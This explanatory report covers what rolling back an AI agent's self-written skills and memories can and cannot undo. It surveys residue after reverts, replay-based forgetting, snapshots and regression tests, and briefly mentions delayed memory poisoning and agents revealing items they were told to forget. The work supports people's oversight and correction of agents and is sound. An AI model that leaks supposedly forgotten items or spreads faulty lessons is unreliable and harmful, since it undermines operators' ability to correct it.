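# What rolling back an AI agent's learned skill or memory can and cannot undo

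## Skills, memories and what a rollback does

A rollback replaces the current version of something with an earlier one. Programmers have long done this with code, and operators of AI agents now do it with the instructions and notes that agents write for themselves. The change takes effect quickly, but only for new tasks that load the restored text. It does not undo anything the agent did, concluded or passed on while using the faulty version, and finding and repairing those effects is a separate and harder job.

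### What settles an agent's behaviour

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in response to text. An LLM agent uses such a model for tasks with many steps. In each turn, the model receives an observation, reasons about it and chooses an action, such as querying a database, changing a file or sending an email. The result of the action becomes the next observation. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills*, write this turn as $o_t \rightarrow r_t \rightarrow a_t \rightarrow o_{t+1}$. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, supplies the tools, manages the text the model sees and keeps the loop running. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skill Evolution*, treat the model and harness together as the agent.

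Using a model does not normally change its weights, the numbers set during training. If an agent behaves differently this week because of something that happened last week, the cause is usually stored text or data that the harness can include in the model's input. Seven layers affect what the agent does next.

| Layer | What it is | How it reaches a new task |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers that training fixed | Always present, until someone retrains or swaps the model |
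| Instructions | Standing text from the developer or user | The harness loads it at the start |
| Skill files | Procedures for particular kinds of task | A short description is always in view; the full text enters when a task calls for it |
| Memories | Notes on past events, facts and preferences | The agent opens them, or the harness looks them up |
| Search index | A lookup structure over documents or memories | A query brings back the closest matches |
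| Tools | Programs the agent can call, such as email or a payment system | The harness offers them to the model |
| Current conversation | The messages, actions and results of the task so far | It starts fresh and fills up with text from the other layers |

A skill is a stored procedure, made of instructions and sometimes scripts, that an agent loads when a task calls for it. In the common format, which the AI company Anthropic introduced and released as an open standard, a skill is a folder containing a SKILL.md file, which begins with a name and description followed by the instructions. Zhou and colleagues describe a skill more formally as a triple $(M, R, C)$, where $M$ is the main instruction document, $R$ the supporting resources and $C$ the conditions for using the skill. The harness loads a skill in stages. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the description is normally in context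 from the start and the instructions load only when the user or the model invokes the skill, according to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*.

A memory is text or data about past events, facts or preferences, stored and given back to the agent in later tasks. *Using agent memory* explains that on Anthropic's platform for hosted agents, memories are text documents in a directory, which the agent reads and writes with the same tools it uses for other files. Several agents can share one memory store, according to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*.

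Skills and memories differ little in practice. Kang (2026), in *Memory-Skill Isomorphism*, built an agent's memory as a skill, with the most important cues in the description, a fuller index in the body and the detailed lessons in reference files. Both skills and memories are stored text that changes what the agent does without changing its weights, so people can revert them easily.

### How one stored item leads to another

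People write many skills by hand, but agents write them too. Claude Code's /verify command builds and runs an application to check a code change. If the command has no recorded steps for launching the project, it works them out and saves them as a skill file, which later runs and other agents follow. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent*, a released product, creates skills on its own, improves them during use and curates its own memory.

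Zhou and colleagues sort the methods for turning experience into skills by four operations, which many systems chain together. An agent can select past runs worth keeping, as the Minecraft-playing agent Voyager does with its successes. It can reduce runs to lessons, as Reflexion does when it turns failed attempts into short corrective rules. It can organise scattered evidence into a structured memory. Or it can package repeated successes as a procedure. Agent Workflow Memory, for example, extracts workflows with triggers and steps from records of earlier interactions.

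When the agent writes a lesson, its context may already hold the skill it was following, the memories it had opened and the results they led to. A derived item is a summary, lesson, skill or other stored item that the agent wrote while an earlier item was in its context. Kang describes the resulting loop, in which stored lessons and procedures shape new actions, the actions produce new evidence, and the agent reflects on that evidence to write the next lessons and procedures.

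Kang also separates two ways of writing, and the difference matters for rollback. History only grows:

$$H_{t+1} = \mathrm{append}(H_t, e)$$

Here $H_t$ is the archive of past outcomes and $e$ is a new piece of evidence. Current procedures change by rewriting:

$$S_{t+1} = \mathrm{validate}(f(S_t))$$

The function $f$ drafts a new version of the procedure $S_t$, and the old version stays in place if the draft fails validation. Reverting a skill restores an earlier version of $S$, but the archive $H$ still contains the outcomes that the faulty procedure produced, and the agent may well consult them the next time it reflects.

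A derived item may not mention its source, so the dependence is easy to miss. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, found that systems treat correcting a stored fact as a local edit. They rarely re-examine the summaries, skills and commitments based on the old value, so stale conclusions can remain alongside the corrected fact. A provenance graph, a record of which stored items came from which others, would at least show which items to re-examine.

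### What happens when someone reverts a file

A revert needs an earlier version. A snapshot is a saved copy of some part of an agent's state, from which an operator can restore that part. A known-good snapshot is one that passed a stated set of checks at a stated time. Skill files are often kept in a code repository, where version control preserves the old texts. Other systems keep old versions in other ways. In *SkillClaw* (2026), the agent that edits skills is instructed to save the old version and its evidence before making any change. The skill library in *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (2026) keeps superseded versions on disk but loads only the one with the highest number, so to restore an older text, an operator has to make it the highest-numbered version again.

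In Anthropic's memory stores, every change to a memory creates a new version that nobody can edit afterwards. There is no restore command, so the operator rolls back by fetching the version they want and writing its content back, which adds another version to the history. The bad text stays in the history until the store discards that version or someone scrubs it with a separate operation called redaction. Anthropic guarantees past versions for only 30 days, apart from the most recent ones, so if a mistake in a busy file takes two months to surface, there may be no earlier version left to restore.

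After the revert, the next task that calls for the skill loads the older text, but a task already under way may still have the bad text in its conversation. Claude Code watches its skill folders and picks up edits without a restart. Once it has loaded a skill, however, the text stays in the conversation for the rest of the session, and the harness does not re-read the file on later turns. If the model invokes the skill again after the revert, the older text should join the conversation while the bad text remains further up. Condensing a long conversation does not reliably remove the bad text, because Claude Code re-attaches the latest invocation of each skill, up to 5,000 tokens (word fragments) per skill, as far as a shared budget allows. Anyone reverting a skill for good reason should also end the sessions that have loaded it.

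Wang and colleagues measured how much removing text from a skill changes behaviour, using real revisions from public repositories. For each rule that a maintainer had added or deleted, they had a model write a request that needed the rule without mentioning it. They then gave the request to models with the old and new versions of the skill and checked the answers for the command, path or identifier specified in the rule. Deleting a rule lowered compliance with it by 27 to 33 percentage points on each of eight open-weight models, about three quarters of the effect of adding one.

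The drop in compliance varied widely around the average. It was only 12 points when the maintainer had deleted a duplicate, but 58 points when the maintainer had replaced the rule with another. These figures come from 27 and 24 cases, and Wang and colleagues call the breakdown exploratory. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a rule that the skill states twice is still in the skill after one statement is deleted. A full revert to a version that never contained the rule should work better than deleting one line.

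All of these results come from single answers, with the skill's text placed in the model's context. Effects shrink when an agent has to decide whether to open the skill. In that setting, four agents kept about half of the gain from an added rule. Reverting a skill probably has less effect there too, because a skill that the agent seldom opens had little influence in the first place.

### An invented example

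In an invented example, a company uses an agent to check incoming invoices. The agent's invoice skill looks for duplicates by comparing invoice numbers. After a duplicate slips through under a new number, the agent writes a new version of the skill that rejects any invoice matching an earlier one in supplier and amount within 30 days. The new version catches real duplicates, but it also rejects valid invoices from a supplier who delivers the same order every week at the same price.

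In a week the agent uses the skill 120 times, wrongly rejects 14 invoices and emails the suppliers to tell them. Several of the rejections concern one firm, and the agent stores the lesson "Supplier X double-bills" in its memory. A second skill, which forecasts the company's cash, starts using the invoice skill's results and leaves the rejected invoices out of its expected payments. Another team's agent copies the invoice skill's file. On day 8 an accountant spots the fault and reverts the original file.

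The revert works. The next invoice meets the old check on invoice numbers, and the supplier with the weekly order gets through. But four kinds of residue remain, residue being anything that survives a rollback and still carries the influence of the reverted item:

- Outputs and decisions. The 14 invoices are still marked as rejected, and the suppliers still have the emails. Nothing in the reverted file identifies which 14 of the 120 decisions were wrong.
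- Lessons. "Supplier X double-bills" sits in the memory store, which the accountant did not touch. The agent may read it the next time an invoice arrives from Supplier X and treat the firm with suspicion, now without the rule that gave rise to the suspicion.
- Dependent skills. The cash-forecast skill still works from a week of results that understate what the company owes.
- Copies. The other team's agent goes on rejecting invoices under the faulty rule. Its file is separate, and a revert in the first team's folder does not reach it.

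The rollback did exactly what the accountant asked. The effects that remain are outside the file, and each needs a different repair. Someone can delete the lesson in seconds once they know it exists, but no one can unsend the emails.

### How much research exists

Very little research deals with rollback. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works from a search that ran to June 2026 and found a rollback mechanism in 27 of them, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and 200 with writing it. The choice of search topics doesn't seem to explain the imbalance, because most of the search rounds deliberately targeted rollback, deletion and related subjects.

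The count of 27 is uncertain because, when a second coder labelled a sample of the works, the two coders agreed on only 11 of the 19 that either had marked as involving rollback. The count also combines three operations that differ greatly in difficulty: restoring a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an effect in the world, such as a payment. Reverting the invoice file belongs with the first, which is the easy one. Ding and colleagues consider the count almost certainly too high for undoing effects in the world.

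Coding agents work in repositories where people can revert any recorded change, but version control covers only the code, not what the agent learned from it. Ding and colleagues give the example of MemRepair, an agent that stores past bug fixes for reuse but does not restore its memory to an earlier state when one of those fixes turns out to be wrong. None of the 435 works reports how often recovery from faulty stored information succeeded, or what resources it took.

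## Three standards for calling a skill or memory undone

Before anyone can report how often recovery succeeds, they have to settle what counts as recovered. Suppose the accountant in the invoice example tells a colleague that the faulty skill is undone. The colleague could take that in three ways:

- Restored text. The stored file or memory is back to its earlier version.
- Counterfactual equivalence. The agent behaves as if it had never had the item. The comparison is with a twin, an imagined agent with the same history except that the item never reached it.
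- Repaired consequences. Someone has put right what the item caused outside the agent. The company has paid the 14 wrongly rejected invoices, say, and the suppliers know that the rejections were a mistake.

A company can meet any one of these standards without meeting the other two.

| What the company does | Restored text | Counterfactual equivalence | Repaired consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverts the skill file and stops there | Yes | No: "Supplier X double-bills" is still in memory | No: 14 invoices are still marked as rejected |
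| Clears out everything the agent derived from the rule, and writes a new check that works just like the old one | No: the wording is new | Yes | No |
| Pays the 14 invoices and apologises, but forgets to revert the file | No | No: the agent will reject the next weekly order | Yes, for the damage so far |

Restored text is easy to check by comparing two files. To check repaired consequences, the company needs a list of what the agent did and time to work through it. Counterfactual equivalence is harder to check, because it requires a comparison with a twin agent that never had the skill or memory. That twin does not exist, so someone has to build it or work out how it would have behaved.

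### Where the idea of a twin comes from

The twin comparison comes from work on data protection. Laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) give people a right to have their personal data erased but don't define erasure precisely. Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020), in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, proposed a test that compares two worlds. In the real world, a person gives a company some data and later asks for its deletion. In the ideal world, the person never contacts the company. Deletion succeeds if the company's stored state and its exchanges with everyone else look the same, or nearly the same, in both worlds. The test is stricter than the GDPR, which on their reading covers the data but not what the company derived from it. It also requires the company to keep records good enough to find the data it must delete.

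Because the test covers exchanges with everyone else, a company that wants to pass it can never show the data to a third party. Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2022) object in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* that this rules out even a public bulletin board, where people post messages for others to read. An agent that sends emails would also fail if it mentioned something in one that it later had to forget. It therefore makes sense to apply the twin comparison to the agent alone and to judge effects on the outside world separately, as repaired consequences.

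Cohen and colleagues also prefer to compare stored state as well as behaviour, because a system could behave correctly now and later publish what it kept. Even without any intent to conceal, an agent may pass every test this week and still have a note in its archive that it will retrieve for a later task.

Researchers who try to remove training data from a model also compare it with a twin, a model retrained from scratch without the data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that the term "machine unlearning" should refer only to matching that retrained model. Making a model refuse certain questions, or stop repeating certain facts, is a different goal.

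The twin may still know about the subject. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) point out that a model retrained without a few examples may still classify them correctly, because it learned the same pattern from other examples. They call removing the influence of particular examples "untraining" and use "unlearning" for removing the whole behaviour that the examples represent. In their terms, counterfactual equivalence is a standard for untraining. For example, a twin of the invoice agent that never had the 30-day rule might still distrust Supplier X if its memory held a note about a genuine duplicate from last year.

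### Forgetting as replay

Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, worked out what counterfactual equivalence means for a running agent and what it costs. They describe a session as a series of steps:

$$R_t = F(R_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad t = 1, \dots, T$$

Here $R_t$ is the agent's state after step $t$, including its working memory, any plans it has not yet carried out, and the key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for text the model has already processed. The observation $o_t$ is whatever arrives from outside at step $t$, such as a user's message, a tool's result or a memory that the harness loads. The function $F$ represents the model and the harness together.

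The item to forget, $z$, first arrives at step $\tau$ as part of the observation $o_\tau$. The twin, whose states are $R_t^{-z}$, receives the same observations, except that $z$ is missing from $o_\tau$. A forgetting method is exact if it takes the agent from its real final state, $R_T$, to the twin's final state, $R_T^{-z}$. If the model chooses its words partly at random, exact equality is too much to expect, so the two agents' future behaviour need only follow nearly the same probabilities.

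The agent and its twin start from the same state and receive the same observations up to step $\tau - 1$, so they pass through identical states until then. Yao and colleagues call this shared part the clean prefix. The real agent has already computed it, so it doesn't need to be computed again.

Everything from step $\tau$ onwards is the tainted suffix. Each step works from the whole previous state, so any later summary, plan or reply may depend on $z$. Certifying that one does not would require tracing influence word by word inside the model.

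The remedy is to restore the state from just before $z$ arrived, then replay the suffix, which is the later observations with $z$ removed. The restored state equals the twin's state at step $\tau - 1$. If the agent then receives what the twin would have received, their states match at every later step through $T$. This result is the splicing theorem, and it is proved by induction over the steps.

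Replay takes $T - \tau + 1$ steps. Take a session of 40 steps in which the item arrives at step 31. The operator restores the state after step 30 and reruns steps 31 to 40:

$$T - \tau + 1 = 40 - 31 + 1 = 10$$

Restarting the session without the item would take 40 steps, four times as many as replay. If the item had arrived at step 2, replay would take 39 steps, saving only one.

No exact method that can only read stored records or run the agent forward can do better in the worst case. Nobody ever ran the twin, so its later states are not in any record, and the method has to compute them one after another. If a turn had nothing to do with $z$, though, the model can read its text back in, which is much faster than generating it again.

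An exact replay has to cover more work when a fault surfaces late. The invoice agent used its faulty rule from the first of the week's 120 invoices, so an exact replay would cover all 120, along with every other task that read the results.

This account assumes that $z$ comes from outside the agent, which creates a further difficulty when the agent wrote the skill itself. Suppose the operator restores the invoice agent to the moment before it wrote the 30-day rule and replays the same observations. Those observations still include the missed duplicate, so a deterministic agent would write the same rule again. The operator has to block that write or remove the skill from the input of every later task that would have loaded it.

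### Three assumptions behind the theorem

#### Deterministic decoding

The theorem assumes that the same state and the same observation always produce the same next state. The servers that run models do not guarantee this, even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable next token. They process several users' requests together in batches, and the batch can affect the order in which numbers are added. Because computers round the results of additions, a different order can give a slightly different total. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation may be repeatable for a given batch, but users cannot control which batch a request lands in.

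A tiny difference can tip a close choice between two tokens, and the rest of the answer then diverges. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) kept a request the same and changed only the other requests in its batch. Under ordinary batching, the outputs agreed in 52.59% of comparisons. Of 188 queries that required a function call, two produced a different call. But an agent makes many calls in a session, and one different call can alter those that follow.

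Engineers can make a model's output deterministic, but this can slow the model down. *LLM-42* (2026) found that an earlier method, which forces every calculation into a fixed order, slowed models considerably, and suggested that this was why operators used deterministic serving mostly for debugging and verification. Qi and colleagues' method instead fixes the layout of the batch, and adds less than 1% to response time compared with standard batching. Its guarantee holds only while the hardware, software and batch size stay the same, so an operator who replays a session on upgraded machines can't rely on it.

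The standard still mostly works when agents are not deterministic. Two agents that never saw the item would also differ from run to run, so it makes little sense to require a repaired agent to match one particular run of the twin. The version of the standard that compares probabilities is the sensible one for most deployed agents.

#### Observations that would have been the same

Replay also assumes that the later observations are the ones the twin would have received. This is reasonable for many tools. If the agent looked up a supplier's address, the harness can look it up again in a saved copy of the database. The assumption can fail when the observations come from people. After the second rejection, a supplier might write to ask what is wrong with its invoices. In the twin's world there were no rejections, so the supplier would have written something else or nothing.

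The formal definition avoids this problem by giving the twin the same later observations as the real agent. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that replay therefore does not cover human messages that would have been different. Replaying the supplier's question gives the agent a complaint about rejections it never made.

People who build undo systems faced this problem long before language models. In *Undo for Operators*, Brown and Patterson (2003) built an email server that let its operator rewind the system, repair a fault and replay the users' recorded actions. If a user had read and deleted a message, and the repair then changed what it said, the user might no longer want it deleted. The cautious course was to cancel the deletion, tell the user and let them decide. The system also did not deliver a message on replay if the sender had already received a final failure notice, because the sender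 might have reacted to the notice in ways the system could not know.

Chandra's *Automated Intrusion Recovery for Web Applications* (2013) describes a system that replays users' recorded clicks and typing on repaired web pages. If the button or text field a user acted on is missing or altered, the system stops replaying that user's actions and asks the user what to do. It can still miss changes that would have affected the user's decision. In one of Chandra's examples, an attacker sets up a transfer of $1,000 but makes the page show $500, and the user clicks to approve it. On replay, the page correctly shows $1,000, but the button has not changed, so the system clicks it again and sends the $1,000, although the user agreed only to $500. To prevent this, the programmer has to add a check for changes to the amount.

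Deleting training data has the same problem. According to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), earlier deletion methods lost their guarantees when people chose what to delete after seeing what the model revealed about them.

#### No committed external effects

The last assumption is that the agent did nothing irrevocable after the item arrived. Yao and colleagues simulate consequential tools during replay so that a payment does not go out twice, but the original payment has still gone. In a formal treatment, *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?*, Zheng, Song and colleagues (2026) state that restoring an agent cannot undo a request already sent. For example, if an agent has authorised payment to one supplier for a school's laptop, rewinding it to compare another supplier does not cancel the authorisation.

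Without such precautions, restoring an agent to a point before an irreversible action can do further harm by leading the agent to repeat the action. This happened in all ten trials in Zheng, Yang and colleagues' *ACRFence* (2026), typically because the new request differed slightly from the old one and the server accepted it as new.

External effects also return to the agent through what it observes. When the replayed invoice agent checks the accounts system, it sees 14 rejected invoices that its twin would never have seen. Unless someone corrects those entries or replays the agent against an earlier copy of the accounts, the agent records the effects of the mistake in its history as an ordinary observation.

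### What deletion left behind in tests

Yao and colleagues tested several ways of forgetting on 280 sessions adapted from three existing sets of agent tasks. The item to forget was a fact loaded from memory in the 100 LongMemEval sessions, and it came from tools in the 100 ToolSandbox and 80 AgentDojo sessions. Each session began without the item. The model then received it and used it in an answer and, in some sessions, a summary or a plan.

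Every method started from the same contaminated state. The researchers could also build the twin by rerunning each session without the item. They counted a leak whenever the item appeared in the agent's final answer, in a tool call or in something it wrote to memory.

A separate test looked for influence that does not show up in words. In each of 30 sessions, a user ruled out one of two nearly equivalent service providers and later withdrew that preference, and the agent then had to choose between them. Each session was run with the providers in both orders.

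| Method | Leaks: LongMemEval | Leaks: ToolSandbox | Leaks: AgentDojo | Avoided the excluded provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 86% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Delete the memory record | 86% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Tell the model to forget | 38% | 72% | 0% | 100% |
| Remove the source text, keep what the agent derived | 84% | 94% | 39% | 80% |
| Selective replay | 0% | 0% | 0% | 32% |
| Full reset, the twin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 32% |

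Deleting the memory record changed none of these measures. The running session already contained the item in its answers, summaries and plans, so the agent did not need to open the record again.

An instruction to forget an item appeared to work perfectly on AgentDojo only because the final task there never required the item. When the researchers asked about the item in six different ways, at least one question got the model to reveal it in every session they tested, on all three sets. One of the questions asked the model what it had been told to forget.

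In the preference test, no agent ever mentioned the withdrawn preference, so a search for the words would have passed every method. But after deletion, the agent still avoided the excluded provider every time. Its twin, which had no such preference, avoided that provider 32% of the time, so 32% is the baseline. Removing the source text lowered avoidance only to 80%, because the model had already restated the preference in its own notes.

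Deleting the item and everything derived from it stopped all measured leaks, but the agent still didn't match the twin because it lacked summaries and plans the twin would have had. Its tool use differed from the twin's by an average of 0.22, on a scale where zero is a perfect match. Doing nothing averaged 0.37, and selective replay scored zero.

Replay also recomputed fewer tokens than a full reset, averaging 133 against 1,235 in sessions that ran for 12 turns after the item arrived. Part of that difference comes from a favourable setup. Half of the later turns had nothing to do with the item, and the test software had a record of which ones, so the model could read them back in without generating them again. A real harness would have to identify those turns. A more ordinary reset, which reuses the cached clean prefix but regenerates everything after it, needed 202 tokens.

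Replay's perfect scores are not very surprising, because the theorem guarantees a match when its assumptions hold, and the tests were built to meet those assumptions. A check with random sampling was more informative. Using separate random seeds, the researchers detected no difference between replayed agents and the twin beyond the twin's own variation from run to run. They note that this does not prove there is no difference.

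The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B, and the researchers repeated the central comparisons on Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. These models have seven or eight billion weights and are far weaker than those behind today's leading agents. A stronger model might follow an instruction to forget more faithfully, or it might be better at reconstructing the item from what remains. The failure of deletion probably depends less on the model, because the text that carried the item was still in the model's input.

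A bigger limit on the results is that each test took place within one session, whereas a faulty skill may shape hundreds of sessions over several weeks. If a company deletes a memory and also ends the running sessions, it removes much of what leaked in these tests. But deletion would still miss summaries and lessons that the agent saved to storage, for the same reason as before.

### The case for counterfactual equivalence

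The results support an argument for using the twin as the standard of forgetting:

1. People undo a skill or memory to stop it influencing what the agent does next.
2. Restoring the text does not reliably stop that influence, which also runs through whatever the agent derived from the item.
3. Influence can continue without appearing in anything the agent says, so a search for the item's wording cannot rule it out.
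4. Behaviour that fits the item does not prove influence either, because an agent without the item will sometimes do the same thing.
5. To separate influence from coincidence, someone has to compare the agent with the same agent minus the item.

It follows that an agent has forgotten an item only if it behaves like the twin.

The deletion tests support the second premise, and the preference test supports the third and fourth. Work on trained models gives similar evidence. Yoon and colleagues cite studies in which rewording a question, or training the model a little more, brought back facts it had supposedly forgotten. They also note that a model that refuses every question on a subject gets a perfect score on many forgetting tests, although a model retrained without the data might well answer some of those questions correctly. The first and last premises are easier to dispute.

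The last standard assumes that there is a fact about how the twin would have behaved, and that someone can find it out. Once people have reacted to the agent, part of the twin's history is unknowable. For example, Supplier X may have responded to the rejections by combining its weekly invoices into one a month. Nobody can know what it would have sent otherwise, so nobody can know what the twin would have learned from it.

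Cohen and colleagues work around this problem with a standard called deletion-as-control, which keeps everyone else's messages as they were and requires only that the system's state could plausibly have come from those messages alone. If Bob copied Alice's post before she deleted it, Bob's copy stays. Yao and colleagues do much the same by giving the twin the real agent's later observations. This standard can be tested, but it leaves other people's reactions in place. The invoice agent would keep the suppliers' complaints and might conclude that those suppliers are difficult. The objection therefore limits what counterfactual equivalence can guarantee, but it doesn't justify restoring only the text when the derived lessons can also be removed.

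Some owners would reject the first premise. They want the faulty rule to stop operating, but they also want the agent to keep a record that the rule failed. A perfect twin of the invoice agent has no record that matching on supplier and amount catches honest weekly orders, so it may well create the same rule after the next duplicate. It also has no record of why a supplier is writing to complain. For these owners, the right comparison is with a twin that never used the rule but has read a short note about what went wrong. This makes testing harder, because the note is itself a lesson drawn from the item and may make the agent too reluctant to run legitimate checks for duplicates.

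For many purposes, restored text is enough. *EASE* (2026), a system that curates an agent's skills, uses rollback to measure the benefit of an edit. It compares task success with the edit in the skill collection and after rolling it back. These trial runs do not feed into the agent's main stream of experience, so they leave no lessons to clean up. Restored text is often enough for ordinary maintenance too. If a skill puts the wrong heading on a weekly report and the agent saves nothing from the task, reverting the file fixes every future report. Replaying a month of sessions to reach the twin's state would take a lot of work and change nothing that anyone cares about.

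## What restoring a known-good snapshot brings back and what it loses

Reverting a file helps only if the earlier version was sound, so operators look for a known-good snapshot. Most of the systems that Ding and colleagues surveyed have no way to restore one. Even a known-good snapshot can contain a fault that its checks missed, or stop working later although nobody has changed it.

### What "known-good" means

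The label on a snapshot should list the checks the snapshot passed, the inputs used, the date, and the model, tools and outside data in place at the time. For the invoice agent, it might read: "Caught 20 of 20 planted duplicates and accepted 200 of 200 ordinary invoices on 1 March, with the current model and the March version of the accounts system." If none of those 200 invoices came from a supplier with a standing weekly order, the snapshot is known-good only for the other suppliers.

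The operator should choose the checks before seeing any results. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes freezing each new version before its final test and testing it on data not used to develop it. An agent that revises a skill until it passes has partly fitted the skill to the test.

Companies also replace their known-good versions from time to time, and small losses can add up. Lonkar derives a limit on the total:

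$$Q(A) - Q(A^{(0)}) \ge -\left(\epsilon + \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \rho_k\right)$$

Here $Q$ is the score on an ability the company wants to protect, $A^{(0)}$ is the first reference version and $A$ is the version now in use. The company has replaced the reference $K$ times, allowing a loss of $\rho_k$ at each replacement, and allows $A$ to score up to $\epsilon$ below the latest reference. With five replacements, and 2 points allowed for each $\rho_k$ and for $\epsilon$, $A$ may score 12 points below the original and still have passed every test. It therefore makes sense to keep the first reference and occasionally compare new versions with it. Lonkar proves the bound assuming that the tests measure the same thing throughout, and has not tried the scheme on a real agent.

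### Hard cases

Suppose the invoice agent writes its 30-day rule on a Monday. That evening the company tests the agent on 50 invoices, none of them a repeat order, and saves a snapshot. The snapshot passes, so it counts as known-good even though it contains the fault. The 2026 survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* describes the same problem with poisoned memories, citing studies in which stored text took effect only after a delay. Once a fault appears, the operator can turn the input that exposed it into a new check and run it on the old snapshots. Monday's snapshot would fail that check and no longer count as known-good.

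Often nobody knows when a fault began. If a test reliably detects the fault, and the fault stayed once it appeared, the operator can test the middle snapshot and keep halving the range. Finding the last clean snapshot among 64 takes about six tests. Without such a test, the operator has to choose a snapshot by description. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves an agent's whole memory at every write and picks a version from a plain-language request to undo something. On LoCoMo, a set of long conversations, it picked exactly the right version 20.5% of the time and had the right version among its top five candidates 38.9% of the time. The researchers kept dates and version numbers out of the requests, so an operator who knows roughly when the fault began should do better.

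A skill can also become outdated while its text stays the same. When a software project releases a new version, the skill may still contain commands or settings that no longer work, which *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) calls "silent staleness." Rolling back doesn't help because the older snapshots are out of date too, so someone has to update the skill.

Agents are unreliable at updating old skills to match new software releases. In one test, researchers gave six leading agents the old skills and the official list of code changes for 105 releases from 57 projects. They scored the agents on F1, which combines the share of stale lines an agent changed with the share of its changes that were to stale lines. Scores ranged from 29.9% to 69.7%. Some agents missed stale text, and others rewrote advice that was still valid. The researchers chose only releases that made part of a skill obsolete, so the results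 don't measure how often releases do so.

### What restoring does well

Snapshots are most valuable when they hold something the agent could not write again. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* by having six models rewrite expert-written skills over thirty rounds. In each round, a model received the latest version of a skill and a one-sentence topic, and was told to find problems and improve the text. It had no tasks to try the skill on and received no feedback. Agents built on the same models then used the rewritten skills.

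On SkillsBench, a set of 87 multi-step tasks, the average pass rate fell by 7.1 percentage points after one rewrite of the skills and by 14.6 after thirty, when every agent had lost at least 10 points. On two sets of single-answer questions, one on logic and one on medical calculations, agents did no better with skills that had been rewritten thirty times than with no skills.

To see what had been lost, the researchers asked each model to write ten skills of its own, given only the topic. They split the expert's text into items, such as paragraphs, list entries and code blocks, and had another model judge which items appeared in those ten drafts. After thirty rounds, 84.2% of the items found in all ten drafts had survived, but only 23.1% of the items found in none, so the models had dropped most of what they would not have written on their own.

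The researchers then put lost items back into the rewritten skills, after removing sentences that contradicted them. The table gives average scores in percent.

| Version of the skill | SkillsBench | Logic questions | Medical calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's original | 40.2 | 86.2 | 89.7 |
| After thirty rewrites | 25.7 | 71.4 | 78.7 |
| Lost items found in at least one draft put back | 30.1 | 75.0 | 80.0 |
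| Lost items found in no draft put back | 34.5 | 80.4 | 83.1 |
| All lost items put back | 35.8 | 80.6 | 84.4 |

On SkillsBench, restoring the expert's own knowledge recovered twice as much as restoring the other lost items. Restoring every lost item still recovered only about 70% of the loss on SkillsBench and about half on the medical questions, probably because the surrounding text was still the rewritten version. A snapshot of the original avoids this problem because it brings back the expert's text intact.

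Thirty rewrites without any feedback is a harsh test, and many systems try out an edit before keeping it. However, Guo and colleagues note that Hermes Agent edits skills without a test by default. The study also began with expert skills. Losing the old version matters less when a model wrote the skill from general knowledge, because it could probably write the skill again.

Restoring an earlier memory also works better than asking a model to disregard what came later. Su and colleagues gave agents a whole conversation and then asked questions as of an earlier point. Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.3% when only told to answer as if the later part had not happened, and 36.1% when their system restored an earlier memory. That is still low, perhaps partly because the system often picked the wrong version.

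### Attaching the checks to the skill

Checks are more useful if they stay with a skill and run again before every edit. *Self-Regression-Test* (Yi, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives each skill a suite of eight tests. A language model writes the tests from records of up to 64 past tasks that used the skill. Some tests check the answer and others check the steps, such as whether the agent removed duplicate passages before ranking search results. The suite also includes tests that fail if the agent repeats a mistake from an earlier failure. Each test is either critical or a warning.

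When the agent proposes a new version of the skill, the system runs the tests and takes one of three actions:

- Commit. If every test passes, the new version replaces the old one.
- Rollback. If more than half of the suite consists of critical failures, the system rejects the new version and keeps the old one.
- Repair. After any other failure, the agent gets up to three attempts to fix the new version. If it still fails, the old version stays.

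"Rollback" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere. The system rejects a version before any real task has used it, so there is nothing to clean up.

The tests stay fixed while the agent makes repairs. Under this setup, 9% of the repaired versions that the system accepted damaged performance on older tasks, compared with 24% when the system wrote new tests while it could see the proposed version.

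Across twelve combinations of task sets and skill-editing methods, the tests raised accuracy on older tasks by 8.3 to 11.4 percentage points. They lowered accuracy on new tasks by 0.8 to 1.5 points. The guarantee behind the method is much more limited than these results might suggest:

$$\Delta \le 1 - \mathrm{Cov}$$

$\Delta$ is the average drop in score on a skill's old tasks after the system accepts an edit to that skill, with each task scored from 0 to 1. $\mathrm{Cov}$ is the share of those tasks that the tests cover. If the tests cover 86% of the tasks, $\Delta$ is at most 0.14, because scores on covered tasks don't drop and the score on any other task can drop by at most 1.

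That reasoning assumes that a skill that passes its tests still performs as well as before on every task they cover. But a given covered task got worse after 4% of accepted edits, compared with 18% for an uncovered task. Covered tasks still accounted for 58% of the total loss because there were so many of them.

The tests can be wrong. For 60 skills, Yi and colleagues recorded faulty outputs as if someone had verified them, then proposed the correct fix. The tests blocked 31% of the fixes. Dropping tests that conflicted with the known right answer cut this to 8%, but that works only where someone has the right answer.

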